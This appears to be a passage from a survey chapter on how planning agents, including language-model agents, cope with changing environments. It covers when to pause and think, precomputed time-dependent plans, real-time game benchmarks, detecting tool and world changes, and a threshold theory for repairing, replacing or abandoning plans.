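An agent can also change how much time it has to plan. In *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution*, O'Ceallaigh and Ruml studied agents that search for their next moves while carrying out the current ones. They measured the total time from receiving a goal to reaching it, so planning adds to the total only when the agent stands still to do it.

Their agent pauses before a move if it expects the value of computation to be positive. To work this out, it treats its estimates of the total time for its best-looking action and for a rival as bell curves rather than single numbers. It then predicts from the recent progress of its search how much the two estimates could shift during a pause. The table gives the total time on four small maps, measured in moves:

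| Map | Plan the whole route first | Never pause after setting off | Pause when it seems worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested dead ends | 166 | 5,322 | 970 |
| Wall | 102 | 717 | 101 |
| Slalom | 177 | 638 | 161 |
| Uniform | 29,578 | 2,997 | 2,997 |

Neither planning the whole route first nor setting off at once works well on every map. Planning first took ten times as long as setting off at once on the uniform map, but setting off at once took 32 times as long as planning first on the map with dead ends. The agent that chose when to pause was best or tied for best on three maps, but on the fourth it took nearly six times as long as planning everything first. Another version never paused but chose how much of its current path to commit to. It needed 4,794 moves on the slalom map, so adjusting the commitment length there did not make up for the lack of extra thinking time. The maps did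 not change while an agent stood still, so the only harm in pausing was lost time.

*Planning Time to Think* (Cserna, Ruml and Frank, 2017) gives the example of a driver who cannot stop on a highway but slows down to study a map before an exit. Standard search methods rule this out because, when two sequences of actions lead to the same place, they discard the slower one. That is correct when planning ends before the trip begins. If planning continues during the trip, the slower sequence may lead to a better decision on arrival because it leaves more time to plan.

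Suppose the robot is approaching a junction. One corridor beyond it will take 60 seconds. The other will take either 40 or 90 seconds, with equal probability, and the robot needs five seconds of computing to find out which. If it drives to the junction in two seconds, it has to choose without knowing, so it takes the 60-second corridor, for a total of 62 seconds. If it drives there in six seconds, it can choose the faster corridor, which takes 50 seconds on average, for an average total of 56 seconds.

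Cserna and colleagues' planner makes this comparison for every action it considers. It predicts how much its estimates for the following choices could change during the action, then calculates the expected time of the choice it would make at the end. On grid maps modeled on a series of highway exits, where wrong turns could not be undone, this planner slowed down before the exits and arrived sooner than a standard one. Because the maps were simple and designed to show the effect, the results show that a slower action can be better, but not how often this happens in practice.

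A changing environment makes slowing down riskier. In the two-corridor example, the robot gains six seconds by driving slowly. If the delay also creates a one-in-ten chance of missing an elevator, and the next one comes a minute later, the expected loss is also six seconds, which cancels the gain. The best place to slow down is therefore somewhere with few hazards and few opportunities to miss. Budd and colleagues' controller used the same logic when it drove to an area of low radiation before doing most of its planning.

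### A plan for every starting time

An agent that knows how its surroundings will change can do its planning before it needs the answer. Thomas, Shimony and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World*, give the example of a food-delivery robot waiting for a cook to finish a meal. The fast road to the customer takes ten minutes and the slow road takes 20, but a freight train will block the fast road from 3:20 to 3:40. The robot doesn't know when the food will be ready, so it prepares an answer for every possible time:

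| Departure | Best plan | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Before 3:20 | Fast road | Ten minutes after departure |
| 3:20 to 3:30 | Slow road | 20 minutes after departure |
| 3:30 to 3:40 | Wait for the train, then take the fast road | 3:50 |
| After 3:40 | Fast road | Ten minutes after departure |

For each partial route, an ordinary planner stores one arrival time, whereas Thomas and colleagues' planner stores a function that gives the arrival time for each departure time. Three numbers largely determine this function: the earliest departure that involves no waiting (α), the time at which the route stops being available (β), and the travel time (Δ). An agent that leaves before α waits along the way and arrives at α + Δ, while one that leaves at time *t* between α and β arrives at *t* + Δ.

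To extend a route *a* by a further stretch *b*, the planner combines their numbers:

α = max(α*ₐ*, α*_b* − Δ*ₐ*)

β = min(β*ₐ*, β*_b* − Δ*ₐ*)

Δ = Δ*ₐ* + Δ*_b*

For example, if the train crossing is one minute from the restaurant and closes at 3:20, a robot can take the fast road only if it leaves before 3:19.

The planner first searches for the best route for the earliest possible departure. It then finds the next departure time at which another route might be better, searches again from that time, and repeats this until it has covered the whole period. When the food is ready, the robot only has to look up the answer, which is almost instant.

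Preparing for every eventuality usually produces an unmanageable number of plans. Thomas and colleagues prove that the number stays small here, growing at most in proportion to the number of roads between places, with a road counted once for each period in which it is open. The result depends on places and roads being either open or closed. If travel times could vary freely with the time of day, the number of plans could grow far faster.

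The alternative is to wait until the start signal and plan then. Thomas and colleagues tested this on three maps where obstacles appeared and disappeared at random. They compared the time needed to find a plan with the time for which the plan remained valid. They also measured how often their own planner could prepare for the next 100 seconds of departures in less than 100 seconds:

| Map | Planning took longer than the plan stayed valid | Preparation kept up with the clock |
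|---|---|---|
| Irregular rooms and long hallways | 0.6% | 34.5% |
| Random walls | 10.8% | 36.1% |
| Regular grid of rooms | 11.1% | 80.5% |

On two of the maps, about one plan in nine had expired by the time it was ready, even though planning typically took only milliseconds. An agent whose plan has expired has to plan again, and the next plan may expire too. Thomas and colleagues chose the obstacle settings to make the search difficult, so these figures are not estimates for an ordinary building.

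Preparation was most useful on the grid of rooms, where waiting to plan often failed and preparing usually kept up. On the map with long hallways, waiting to plan almost always worked, and preparation was slow because the best route changed frequently. With 30 minutes to prepare instead of 100 seconds, the planner succeeded on 60 percent of the problems on the hallway map, 78 percent on the map with random walls and 96 percent on the grid of rooms.

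A faster option is to search for a single plan but keep its function, which gives the latest possible departure. This took no longer than an ordinary search, and the agent knows as soon as the search finishes whether the plan is still usable. Without that departure time, an agent might discover halfway through the trip that it left too late.

All these methods assume that the planner knows every future change. That is reasonable for train timetables and shop hours but not for doors that people open and close. Unexpected changes in the agent's own timing are easier to handle. In one railway hub application, each train keeps a plan for every possible delay. A train that runs late can then switch to a safe route at once and inform the others, which adjust their own plans.

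### Language models against a running clock

Language models take seconds or minutes to reason, so their plans can be out of date by the time they finish, even in environments that change slowly. Wen and colleagues measure time in tokens in their games, which advance one step each time the agent has generated a set number of tokens, between 4,000 and 32,000. This way, the results don't depend on server speed. In a check using DeepSeek's models, running time rose almost linearly with the number of tokens.

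A step of 8,000 tokens lasts about six minutes at the measured speed of 0.047 seconds per token. The games therefore test long reasoning in a slowly changing world, not quick reflexes.

Wen and colleagues compared three agents. The reactive agent used DeepSeek V3, which answers without a long period of reasoning, and chose a new action at every step. The planning agent used DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length, and wrote plans of several actions. The third agent, AgileThinker, ran both models at once. The table shows average scores over the three games, where 1 is the highest score that any agent achieved:

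| Difficulty | Tokens per step | Reactive agent | Planning agent | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8,000 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| Medium | 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Hard | 8,000 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Medium | 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Medium | 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The reactive agent did well in easy games but didn't plan far enough ahead for hard ones. The planning agent did well when the game was slow and failed almost completely when it was fast. AgileThinker was never far behind the better of the two, and it was well ahead when the game was both difficult and fast.

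AgileThinker runs two threads in parallel. The planning thread reasons continuously about a snapshot of the game, often for several steps. The reactive thread starts only near the end of each step. It receives the latest state of the game and whatever the planning thread has written so far, and chooses an action before the step ends. In Snake, the planning thread might work out that eating the nearest apple leads into a trap. The reactive thread can use that warning even though the snake has moved since the snapshot.

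If the reactive thread starts too late, it can't finish reading the advice and choosing an action, but if it starts too early, it misses the planning thread's latest reasoning and then sits idle. The best allowance for the reactive thread was about 5,000 of the 8,000 tokens in Freeway, a game where the player crosses lanes of traffic, and about 2,000 in the other two games. These values roughly matched the length of the reactive model's longest answers when their length wasn't limited.

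### Fast play and slow study

*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in faster games. Its benchmark, RealtimeBench, has 180 tasks in six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. The models receive text descriptions of the game, and the previous control stays active until a new action takes effect.

Pan and colleagues distinguish a model's response time from the age of its action, which is the time between the observation and the moment the action takes effect. Action age therefore includes any wait after the response. In their version of Snake, the snake moves every 667 milliseconds. In one game, turning left was safe when the model observed the board, but the model took 824 milliseconds to respond. By then the snake had moved down a square, and turning left from there led it into a fatal trap. Even a 300-millisecond response could have an action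 age of 667 milliseconds, because the turn would have to wait for the next move.

One study compared GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, which scores a list of possible actions and took about half a second. When the games paused for each response, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six types of game. It averaged 43.9 and Jev averaged 28.3, on a scale where 100 means reaching a set target. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 and Jev 13.51. Keeping the games running therefore cut GPT-6.1-sol's average by 97 percent and Jev's by about half.

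Their remedy is to move the slow reasoning to the time between games. Jev plays alone, and GPT-6.1-sol acts as its teacher in a cycle of four steps:

1. Jev plays a set of practice tasks at normal speed.
2. The teacher studies the failures, then returns to saved positions and tries out other actions while the game is paused.
3. The teacher drafts instructions, Jev tries them at normal speed, and the teacher revises them.
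4. Jev keeps the new instructions only if they improve its average score on a separate set of tasks.

The resulting instructions are short rules, such as releasing the jump button before starting another jump in Mario, or keeping an escape route open in Snake. Two cycles raised Jev's average from 13.51 to 24.19 on tasks not used in the teaching, with gains in all six types of game. That is still below its average of 28.3 in paused games without any teaching.

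Most of the benefit depended on practice. When the teacher wrote instructions from the failures alone, Jev scored 13.08 after one cycle, slightly below where it started. Adding only the teacher's experiments gave 14.14, adding only Jev's trials gave 13.07, and adding both gave 19.35. The versions with more practice also used more computing, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the combination itself. Still, these results are a good reason to distrust advice that nobody has tested at full speed.

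The same instructions also helped models that had not taken part in the teaching. One small model's score rose from 12.22 to 25.05. A larger model's score rose from 16.62 to 20.43, although its Tetris score fell from 33 to 24. Each set of instructions covered one type of game, and Pan and colleagues did not test them on unfamiliar games.

### When each remedy fails

An agent that thinks too slowly for its environment can think less, think in parallel with acting, prepare answers beforehand, or buy time.

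**Thinking less** works when a quick answer is nearly as good as a slow one. It fails when the decision requires foresight, as the reactive agent's scores in the hard games show. It also fails when the model is not an anytime algorithm, meaning one that has a usable answer whenever it is stopped. When Wen and colleagues cut R1 off after 4,000 tokens so that it could act at every step, it usually had no action ready, and its average score was 0.01, compared with 0.39 for V3. Choosing a model for speed alone doesn't work either. Two of the models that Pan and colleagues tested responded faster than Jev, in 0.25 and 0.41 seconds, but scored only 7.42 and 1.65.

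Thinking in parallel suits environments where the details change quickly but the main considerations stay the same, because advice based on an old snapshot is still useful. It offers little benefit when the agent has very little or very much time to think per step. In Snake with 4,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent alone scored 0.48, while AgileThinker, which runs reactive and planning threads together, scored 0.42. With 32,000 tokens, the planning agent alone scored 0.96 and AgileThinker 0.83, perhaps because the reactive thread sometimes overrode a sound plan. Running two models also takes more computing, but this explains only a small part of the benefit. When the threads had to take turns on the same resources, AgileThinker's average fell only from 0.77 to 0.72. In practice, many companies hide their models' reasoning, so a second model can't read it until the final answer appears.

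**Preparing answers beforehand** removes almost all the delay if the agent can foresee the situations it will face. Thomas and colleagues' robot can do so from timetables, and Jev can from repeated play. Wen and colleagues also had R1 write a program that chose the actions. In hard games of Freeway, where a simple search finds a safe path, the program scored 0.53 and AgileThinker 0.51. In hard games of Snake, where no simple rule is enough, the program scored 0.06 and AgileThinker 0.39. Preparation also requires a safe place to practice, such as a game in which a teacher can return to a saved position repeatedly. A robot can't undo a mistake like dropping a parcel down a stairwell. And if the building changes after the preparation, the stored answers may be wrong with no sign of it.

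**Buying time** works only if the agent can wait safely and its best option won't soon expire. Waiting was dangerous in Lin and colleagues' windy grid, where the agent drifted while it thought. Sometimes an agent can make waiting safer by choosing what happens in the meantime. In a game where a bird flaps through gaps between pipes, Jev scored about the same with the clock running as with it paused. Pan and colleagues suggest that this is because each action is a schedule of several flaps, which continues until the next response. An action that lasts through the wait makes a slow response less harmful, but it also commits the agent for longer.

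These remedies can be combined. A delivery robot could look up a prepared route and set off at once, search for a better one as it drives, and slow down before a one-way door if the search has not finished. None of this will help much if the robot would choose badly even if the world paused while it planned. GPT-6.1-sol, for example, scored less than half of the target on average when the games paused while it decided.

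## When a plan breaks: noticing it, then repairing, replacing or abandoning it

Suppose the delivery robot is on its way to the elevator when someone takes the elevator out of service. The robot's plan no longer works, but the robot has to notice this before it can repair the plan, make a new one or give up on the delivery.

An agent that is good at fixing failures may still miss most of them. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) describes a way to test detection and repair separately. An AI agent writes a program, which then runs without the agent in an altered environment, where, for example, an action has a different effect or an observation is delayed. For each failure, the researchers record whether the program's own checks raise an alarm. They also call the agent back after every failure, without hinting at what changed, and record whether it can repair the program.

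### Looking for changes without being asked

*BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tests whether language models with web search look for recent events that affect their answers. It uses two kinds of questions about each event, direct and indirect. One event is the death of the computer scientist Tony Hoare in March 2026. The direct question is whether Hoare is alive. The indirect question doesn't name him, but asks for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword for a new book on programming languages. A model that recommends Hoare has failed to discover his death.

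All the events happened after the models' training data ended, so the models could learn about them only by searching. A model might also leave Hoare out by chance, so Phukan and colleagues kept an indirect question only if the model recommended the person in all three trial answers with search turned off. They tested eight models on deaths and on public figures leaving office, using up to 200 questions of each type per model.

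With their own search tools and high reasoning effort, models were less accurate on indirect questions than on direct ones, by a median of 27.5 percentage points for deaths and 15 for departures from office. With low effort, the gaps were 40.5 and 18.7 points. One model had a gap of 51.5 points on deaths even at high effort. Most models answered nearly all the direct questions correctly, so the information was easy to find.

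The models failed mainly because they didn't search for the relevant facts. Phukan and colleagues also gave every model the same search tool, so the researchers could read all the queries. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort level, at least 75 percent of the failures on questions about deaths involved no search or only searches about other matters. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.7 skipped searching on 23 percent of the indirect questions about deaths. When it made at least two searches, it answered 78 percent correctly, close to the median of 82 percent for the other models. Higher effort helped almost entirely because it made models check facts they had taken for granted at lower effort.

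Models checked whether someone still held an office more often than whether someone was still alive, perhaps because officeholders change routinely. It makes sense to check volatile facts more often, but the damage from a change matters too. If there is a 1 percent chance that the elevator is out of service, and a robot would lose five minutes by finding out on arrival, checking beforehand is worthwhile if it takes less than three seconds.

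Phukan and colleagues doubt that an agent could check everything. Someone who recommends a speaker never states that the speaker is alive, so the agent first has to work out what it has assumed. When a candidate fails a check, the agent also has to find a replacement and check them too. And some changes don't contradict any assumption that an agent would think of. For example, an agent planning a safari could confirm that a wildlife reserve is open and still send the user there after a drought has driven the animals away.

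### Missing and misreading signs of failure

In other experiments, the environment gives the agent evidence that its plan has failed. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 227 tasks in which a change partway through ruins the obvious plan. In one, ticket prices shift while the agent is buying the cheapest flight. The nine types of change include expiring deadlines, restricted routes and failures that spread from one part of a task to another. Some tasks become impossible, and the agent has to recognize this and tell the user.

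The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded on 35 percent of the tasks. DeepSeek V3.2, the best model with publicly available weights, succeeded on 32 percent. Hui and colleagues also gave three models eight attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded, but the best still solved fewer than half. When they removed the changes, all four models they compared did better, and the models' ranking changed substantially. A test in a static environment is therefore a poor way to choose an agent for a changing one. All these models date from May 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may score higher.

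By comparing successful and failed attempts, Hui and colleagues found three common errors:

- **Acting on old information.** One agent kept retrying a route after something had blocked it.
- **Misreading the cause.** Another agent treated a regulatory restriction as a technical fault and tried to fix the wrong thing.
- **Not checking the new plan.** A third agent moved resources to where they were needed, then stopped without noticing that they were insufficient.

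Hui and colleagues then edited training examples so that the agent in them diagnosed each failure, looked at the environment again and verified the result. A small model trained on the edited examples succeeded on 25 percent of tasks, with an average of 15 tool calls. The same model trained on the original examples succeeded on 23 percent, with 33 calls. Before this training, it had succeeded on 11 percent. The editing therefore more than halved the number of tool calls but only slightly increased the success rate.

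Some failures are much easier to notice than others. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, created 400 tasks using 270 simulated tools. They ran each task once without faults and once with each of four types of fault, 2,000 cases in total. An explicit fault produces an error message. An implicit fault produces an answer that looks normal but makes no sense, such as a negative number of items in stock. Either kind can be temporary, in which case calling the tool again works, or permanent, in which case the agent has to find another tool or stop if there is none.

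Zhu and colleagues tested nine models, with and without a prompt that warned of tool failures and suggested ways to recover. The table gives the percentage of tasks that two of the models completed:

| Type of fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 76 | 71 | 69 |
| Error message, temporary | 49 | 76 | 60 | 65 |
| Error message, permanent | 27 | 40 | 30 | 43 |
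| Wrong answer, temporary | 6 | 28 | 7 | 43 |
| Wrong answer, permanent | 6 | 25 | 9 | 34 |

An agent can fix any temporary fault by calling the tool again, whether the fault is explicit (an error message) or implicit (a wrong answer). Without a warning, though, both models nearly always failed when the answer was wrong, presumably because they believed it. The warning helped a great deal, which suggests that the models could often recover but didn't suspect they needed to. Even with the warning, the nine models' average recovery rate was 37 percentage points lower for implicit faults than for explicit ones.

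Larger models may not solve this problem quickly. Among the six models with public weights, a tenfold increase in size was associated with an 18-point rise in success when there were no faults, but only a 5-point rise in recovery from faults. The trend is rough because it is based on so few models, and they come from several developers.

An agent may also miss a change because its picture of the environment was already incomplete. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) tests agents that explore an environment, describe how it works, and describe it again after it changes. The two descriptions were identical in 36 percent of the relevant episodes overall, and in 66 percent for the model GPT-6-Luna. Agents tended to settle early on explanations that were mostly correct but left out some factors, which would make later changes in those factors hard to detect.

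### Taking measurements without using them

An agent may collect new information without letting it affect the plan. *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) gave agents a year to find good climate settings for a simulated greenhouse with four compartments. Each crop took 180 days, and after planting one, an agent could only let it grow or destroy it. The agent could read sensors as the crop grew. It could also leave some compartments empty at first, then plant them midseason using what it had learned.

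Ding and Feng tested three low-cost language models on 48 simulated sites. In 94 to 100 percent of the trials with sensor access, depending on the model, the agent planted nothing new until the whole first batch had finished. Before then, the agents read a sensor channel about six to eight times on average, but these readings could not affect what they planted. An agent stopped a crop early in only one trial.

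Ignoring the sensors probably did little harm. Ding and Feng also ran a standard optimization program that used midseason readings to decide what to plant in two of the compartments. It earned 33.6 euros per square meter with sensor access and 34.3 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The harvest totals apparently contained most of the useful information. The language models earned only 28 to 30 euros, mainly because they started from worse settings and chose less useful experiments.

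The result fits the value of computation, by which a measurement is worth nothing if it cannot change a decision. An agent therefore benefits from monitoring only if it still has something to decide when the readings arrive. SlowLab is weaker evidence about volatility because each site's hidden properties stayed the same all year.

### Repairing a plan or making a new one

Once the robot knows that its plan has failed, it can repair the damaged part or replan from scratch. Repair isn't guaranteed to be faster. Nebel and Koehler proved in 1995 that, in the worst case, reusing an old plan takes as much computing as making a new one. For example, a single locked door might make every later turn on the robot's route wrong, so that the old route is no help. Nebel and Koehler also showed that preserving as much of the old plan as possible can be even harder than replanning, because the robot can't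 stop at the first route that works and has to find the one that changes the least.

Fritz and McIlraith (2012), in *Generating Optimal Plans in Highly-Dynamic Domains*, argue that the worst case matters less in practice, because many changes are irrelevant or affect only a few of the options. Their planner records the conditions under which each option works. In one of their examples, a soccer robot plans to turn toward the goal and then drive there with the ball, which works only if the ball is within ten centimeters. The robot has to revise its plan if the ball rolls away, but can ignore the change if it rolls closer. On one test problem, updating the old search after a change was about 11 times faster than replanning when some further search was needed, and 34 times faster when none was.

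The speed of a repair matters because the world may change again before the repair is finished. Suppose planning takes ten seconds, and repairing the plan to account for changes during that time takes eight. Fewer changes happen in eight seconds than in ten, so the next repair might take six seconds, and so on until the plan is up to date. An agent that replans from scratch needs about ten seconds every time, so its plan may never be up to date.

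Fritz and McIlraith tested this by making ten changes in the time that planning would normally take. On one problem with moderately large changes, their planner caught up in 93 percent of runs when it dealt with each change immediately, but in only 6 percent when it finished planning first. On another problem, neither method caught up in more than 20 percent of runs at this rate of change, so repair lets a planner cope with more change, but only up to a limit.

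Repair also tends to keep more of the old plan. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) compared repair with replanning by plan distance, the number of actions that differ between the old plan and its replacement. In one set of problems, repair changed 8.9 percent of the actions in the first step of the original plan, while replanning changed 66 percent. Sometimes only 15 to 20 percent of a plan survived replanning. Repair was also faster, as *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) notes, and its advantage grew with the size of the problem. Replanning changes so much because an ordinary planner does not favor the old plan. If two routes are equally good, it may choose either.

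Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, compared three ways to revise a trip after a flight, hotel or attraction becomes unavailable. In the replanning method, a language model extracts the traveler's requirements and a solver builds a whole new trip. The repair method, which uses no language model, divides the trip into tasks and subtasks, replans around the failed part, and widens the repair if that doesn't work. In the editing method, a language model changes the trip directly by adding, replacing or deleting items.

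Yuan and colleagues tested the methods on 500 trips with one disruption and 200 with two or three at once. The table shows the results with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the model for the two methods that need a language model. The change counts include only successful revisions.

| | Replanning | Repair | Direct editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, one disruption | 97.0% | 96.8% | 87.8% |
| Success, several disruptions | 93.0% | 89.0% | 67.0% |
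| Items changed, one disruption | 6.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Items changed, several disruptions | 9.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Average time, one disruption | 5.1 s | 2.1 s | 14.2 s |
| Average time, several disruptions | 6.5 s | 20.2 s | 31.6 s |

No method was best on every measure. With one disruption, repair succeeded as often as replanning and changed far less of the trip. With several disruptions, replanning succeeded somewhat more often than repair when using Gemini, but less often with two other language models, where its success rate was 84 to 86 percent. Repair usually took about two seconds, but its average time was high because it reached its 300-second limit in 12 of the 200 cases with several disruptions. Small changes can also take a lot of computing. With one disruption, direct editing used about 23,000 tokens per trip, compared with about 1,400 for replanning.

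In 125 of the trips with one disruption, no valid revision existed, and the right response was to say so. Most versions of the three methods recognized all or nearly all of these cases, but replanning with DeepSeek V4 Flash missed 32 percent of them, and direct editing with Qwen 3.8 Flash missed 52 percent. An agent that revises plans well may therefore still fail to recognize when a plan can't be repaired.

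These results are about three particular programs, not repair and replanning in general. The replanning method had no instruction to stay close to the original trip, and one that preferred similar trips would probably change fewer items. Yuan and colleagues told each method exactly what had become unavailable, so the results don't measure how hard it is to notice a change.

### Deciding which finished work to keep

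When a plan breaks partway through a task, the agent may be able to reuse some of its work. Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, considers an agent that has searched for hotels and narrowed the list by location, then by rating. The user then asks for a hotel near the airport instead. The original search is still useful, but the agent has to redo both later steps. Because the required rating hasn't changed, an agent that considers the rating step by itself might wrongly keep its result, which came from a list of hotels in the wrong place.

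Chowdhury proves that no fixed rule that considers each step separately can always avoid both reusing outdated results and redoing valid work. He proposes instead asking the language model only once what kind of change the user made. An ordinary program then follows the recorded dependencies between steps to find every result the change affects.

On 1,080 travel-planning tasks, correctly choosing which parts of the plan to keep cost 43 percent less than starting again. GPT-4o achieved 44 percent of the possible savings when it judged each step separately. It achieved 90 percent when it classified the change once, even though the users in this test described their changes indirectly. The method needs a complete record of which steps depend on which, and it can't undo actions such as sending an email.

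Keeping the old conversation can also hold back an agent that keeps its finished work. Chowdhury ran GPT-5 on 120 of the revised tasks. It succeeded on 11 percent when it kept its work and the whole conversation, no better than when it started over. When it kept its work but replaced the conversation with a summary of what was done and what remained, it succeeded on 52 percent.

### A threshold for repairing, replacing or abandoning

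Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, turns the choice into a calculation. Suppose *n* actions of the plan remain, and a disruption means that the agent has to recheck a share *d* of them. Tewari calls *d* the depth of the damage. The payoffs of the three responses are:

Repair: *V* − Δ(*d*) − *c*ᵣ(*d*) − *σδ*ᵣ(*d*)*n*

New plan: *V* − *c*ₚ − *σδ*ₚ*n*

Abandon: *W*

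*V* is the value of the best plan still available, and Δ(*d*) is how much worse the repaired plan is than that one. *c*ᵣ(*d*) and *c*ₚ are the resources needed to make the repair and the new plan, and *δ*ᵣ(*d*) and *δ*ₚ are their plan distances divided by *n*. *σ* is the harm that each unit of plan distance does to people or other agents who rely on the old plan. *W* is the value of giving up, for example by handing the task to a person.

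Repairing deeper damage takes more effort and gives a worse result, but the value of a new plan doesn't depend on the depth of the damage. The agent should therefore repair the plan when the damage is shallower than a threshold depth, *d*\*, and replan when it is deeper. If a new plan is worth less than abandoning the goal (*W*), the agent should never replan, but should repair shallow damage and abandon the goal when the damage is deep.

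Tewari's example values are *n* = 30, *V* = 40, *c*ₚ = 3, *δ*ₚ = 0.8, *c*ᵣ(*d*) = 6*d*^1.2, Δ(*d*) = 8*d*^1.5 and *δ*ᵣ(*d*) = 0.25*d*. They give these payoffs:

| Depth of damage (*d*) | Repair, *σ* = 0 | New plan, *σ* = 0 | Repair, *σ* = 0.25 | New plan, *σ* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 39.4 | 37.0 | 39.2 | 31.0 |
| 0.5 | 34.6 | 37.0 | 33.6 | 31.0 |
| 0.9 | 27.9 | 37.0 | 26.2 | 31.0 |

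If nobody else relies on the plan (*σ* = 0), the threshold is about 0.32, so the agent should replan when half of the plan needs rechecking. If *σ* is 0.25, the threshold rises to about 0.65, so the agent should repair the same damage instead of replanning. Once *σ* reaches about 0.67, repair is at least as good as a new plan at every depth.

Abandoning the plan is best when *σ* is high, the damage is deep and the agent has a good alternative. Suppose *σ* is 0.4 and *W* is 30, which makes a new plan worth only 27.4. Repair is worth 33.1 at a damage depth of 0.5, so the agent should repair the plan, but at 0.9 repair is worth only 25.2, so the agent should abandon the plan.

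The theory also says when to keep a plan that is worse than a new one. Repair is at least as good as replanning when

*σ* ≥ [Δ(*d*) + *c*ᵣ(*d*) − *c*ₚ] / (*n*[*δ*ₚ − *δ*ᵣ(*d*)])

The numerator is what the agent loses by repairing, apart from any effect on others, and the denominator is how much less the repair changes the plan. At a depth of 0.5, the agent loses 2.44 by repairing but reduces the plan distance by about 20, so repairing is worthwhile if each unit of distance does at least 0.12 of harm.

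As replanning takes fewer resources, the threshold for doing it falls. Tewari concludes that if replanning took no resources, an agent would have no reason to keep a damaged plan unless others depended on it. This assumes that the planner always returns the best plan and that switching plans wastes no time. Neither was true when Honda and colleagues' robot used the random route planner.

### How damage spreads through a plan

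One broken action can affect many others, because later actions may depend on its result. Tewari shows that if every action is equally likely to break, the average number that the agent has to recheck is

1 + *R*/*n*

where *R* is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or through actions in between.

Suppose the delivery robot has a 20-step plan in which each step depends on all the steps before it. The plan has 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs in which one step depends on another. When a step breaks, the robot has to recheck that step and every step that depends on it, which is 1 + 190/20 = 10.5 steps on average. Now suppose the plan consists of four separate errands of five steps each. Each errand has ten pairs, so the total is 40 and the average falls to 1 + 40/20 = 3 steps.

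The difference can change the best response. With the threshold of 0.32 from the example above, the robot should repair the plan if a break affects six steps or fewer. In the serial plan, it should therefore repair a break in any of the last six steps but make a new plan after a break in any of the first 14. In the plan with four errands, a break never affects more than five steps, so the robot should always repair it. An agent that expects disruptions can make its plans easier to repair by keeping separate tasks independent.

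The formula gives the average number of steps to recheck, not the number that will fail. If a second elevator goes to the same floor, the robot can replace one step and keep all the later ones. The formula is exact only for a single broken action. When several actions break at once, some later steps may depend on more than one of them, so adding the separate averages can overestimate how many steps need rechecking.

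### Small damage, repeated damage and diagnosis

If every revision, however small, takes some fixed amount of effort, an agent should tolerate small mismatches between its plan and the world, even if it would not choose the same plan again. Tewari also assumes that each repair makes the plan slightly harder to carry out, and calls this burden "patch debt". If patch debt can grow large enough, the agent should eventually make a new plan even when the latest damage is minor. The patch debt assumption fails for repairs that also simplify the plan.

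In 22 of 25 numerical examples, more frequent disruptions made it best to tolerate a larger mismatch before revising the plan, because a repaired plan would soon break again. But mismatches also build up faster in a volatile environment, so the agent may still revise its plan more often, which is consistent with the earlier result that volatility calls for shorter commitments.

The agent may know that something is wrong without knowing how deep the damage is. It can investigate before choosing a response, but this takes time. If *U*(*d*) is the payoff of repair and *B* is the payoff of the better alternative, either a new plan or abandoning, the value of a diagnosis is

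E[max(*U*(*d*), *B*)] − max(E[*U*(*d*)], *B*)

The agent should diagnose the damage to its plan if the diagnosis is likely to improve its choice of response enough to justify the effort. The diagnosis has no value if the same response would be best whatever it revealed.

Suppose *σ* is 0 in the example above, and the damage is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. Without a diagnosis, the agent's best choice is a new plan, worth 37. With one, the agent can repair shallow damage, which is worth 39.4, and replan if the damage is deep, which is worth 37, for an average of 38.2. A diagnosis is therefore worthwhile if making it lowers that average by less than about 1.2. If the damage is instead either 0.5 or 0.9, a new plan is best either way, so the agent should replan without investigating. "Always replan" is a good rule where damage is reliably deep and a new plan is better than giving up.

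### Evidence for the threshold theory

Tewari checked the results with a separate program, which evaluated the three payoffs about 1.6 million times across 3,946 random sets of values and found no exception to the threshold rule. The formula for the spread of damage was correct for all 600 random plans tested. These checks are good evidence that the mathematics is right, but they can't show whether real agents and plans meet its assumptions.

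The evidence from experiments is much weaker. Tewari compares the theory with the results of Yuan and colleagues, in which replanning clearly outperformed repair only when there were several disruptions and the replanner used the strongest language model. The theory likewise favors replanning when damage is deep and replanning is reliable. But Tewari judged where the experimental results fit in the theory without estimating any of its quantities from the data. Four broad comparisons that were already known when Tewari wrote the theory are a weak test of it. The finding that repair changes less of a plan doesn't test the theory, because the theory assumes it.

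Tewari reports no experiments with deployed agents. Running one would require both repairing and replanning after the same disruptions, to estimate how much worse repaired plans are than new ones. It would also require a value for *σ*, which depends on how much changes to a plan burden the people who supervise the agent. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI, and, as the paper discloses, may hold investments whose value these ideas could affect.

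The theory also assumes that the agent already knows something has gone wrong. In the experiments by Phukan, Zhu and their colleagues, many agents never realized that it had. A better rule for choosing between repair and replanning would help those agents little until they became better at noticing failures.

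## Teaching language-model agents when to plan

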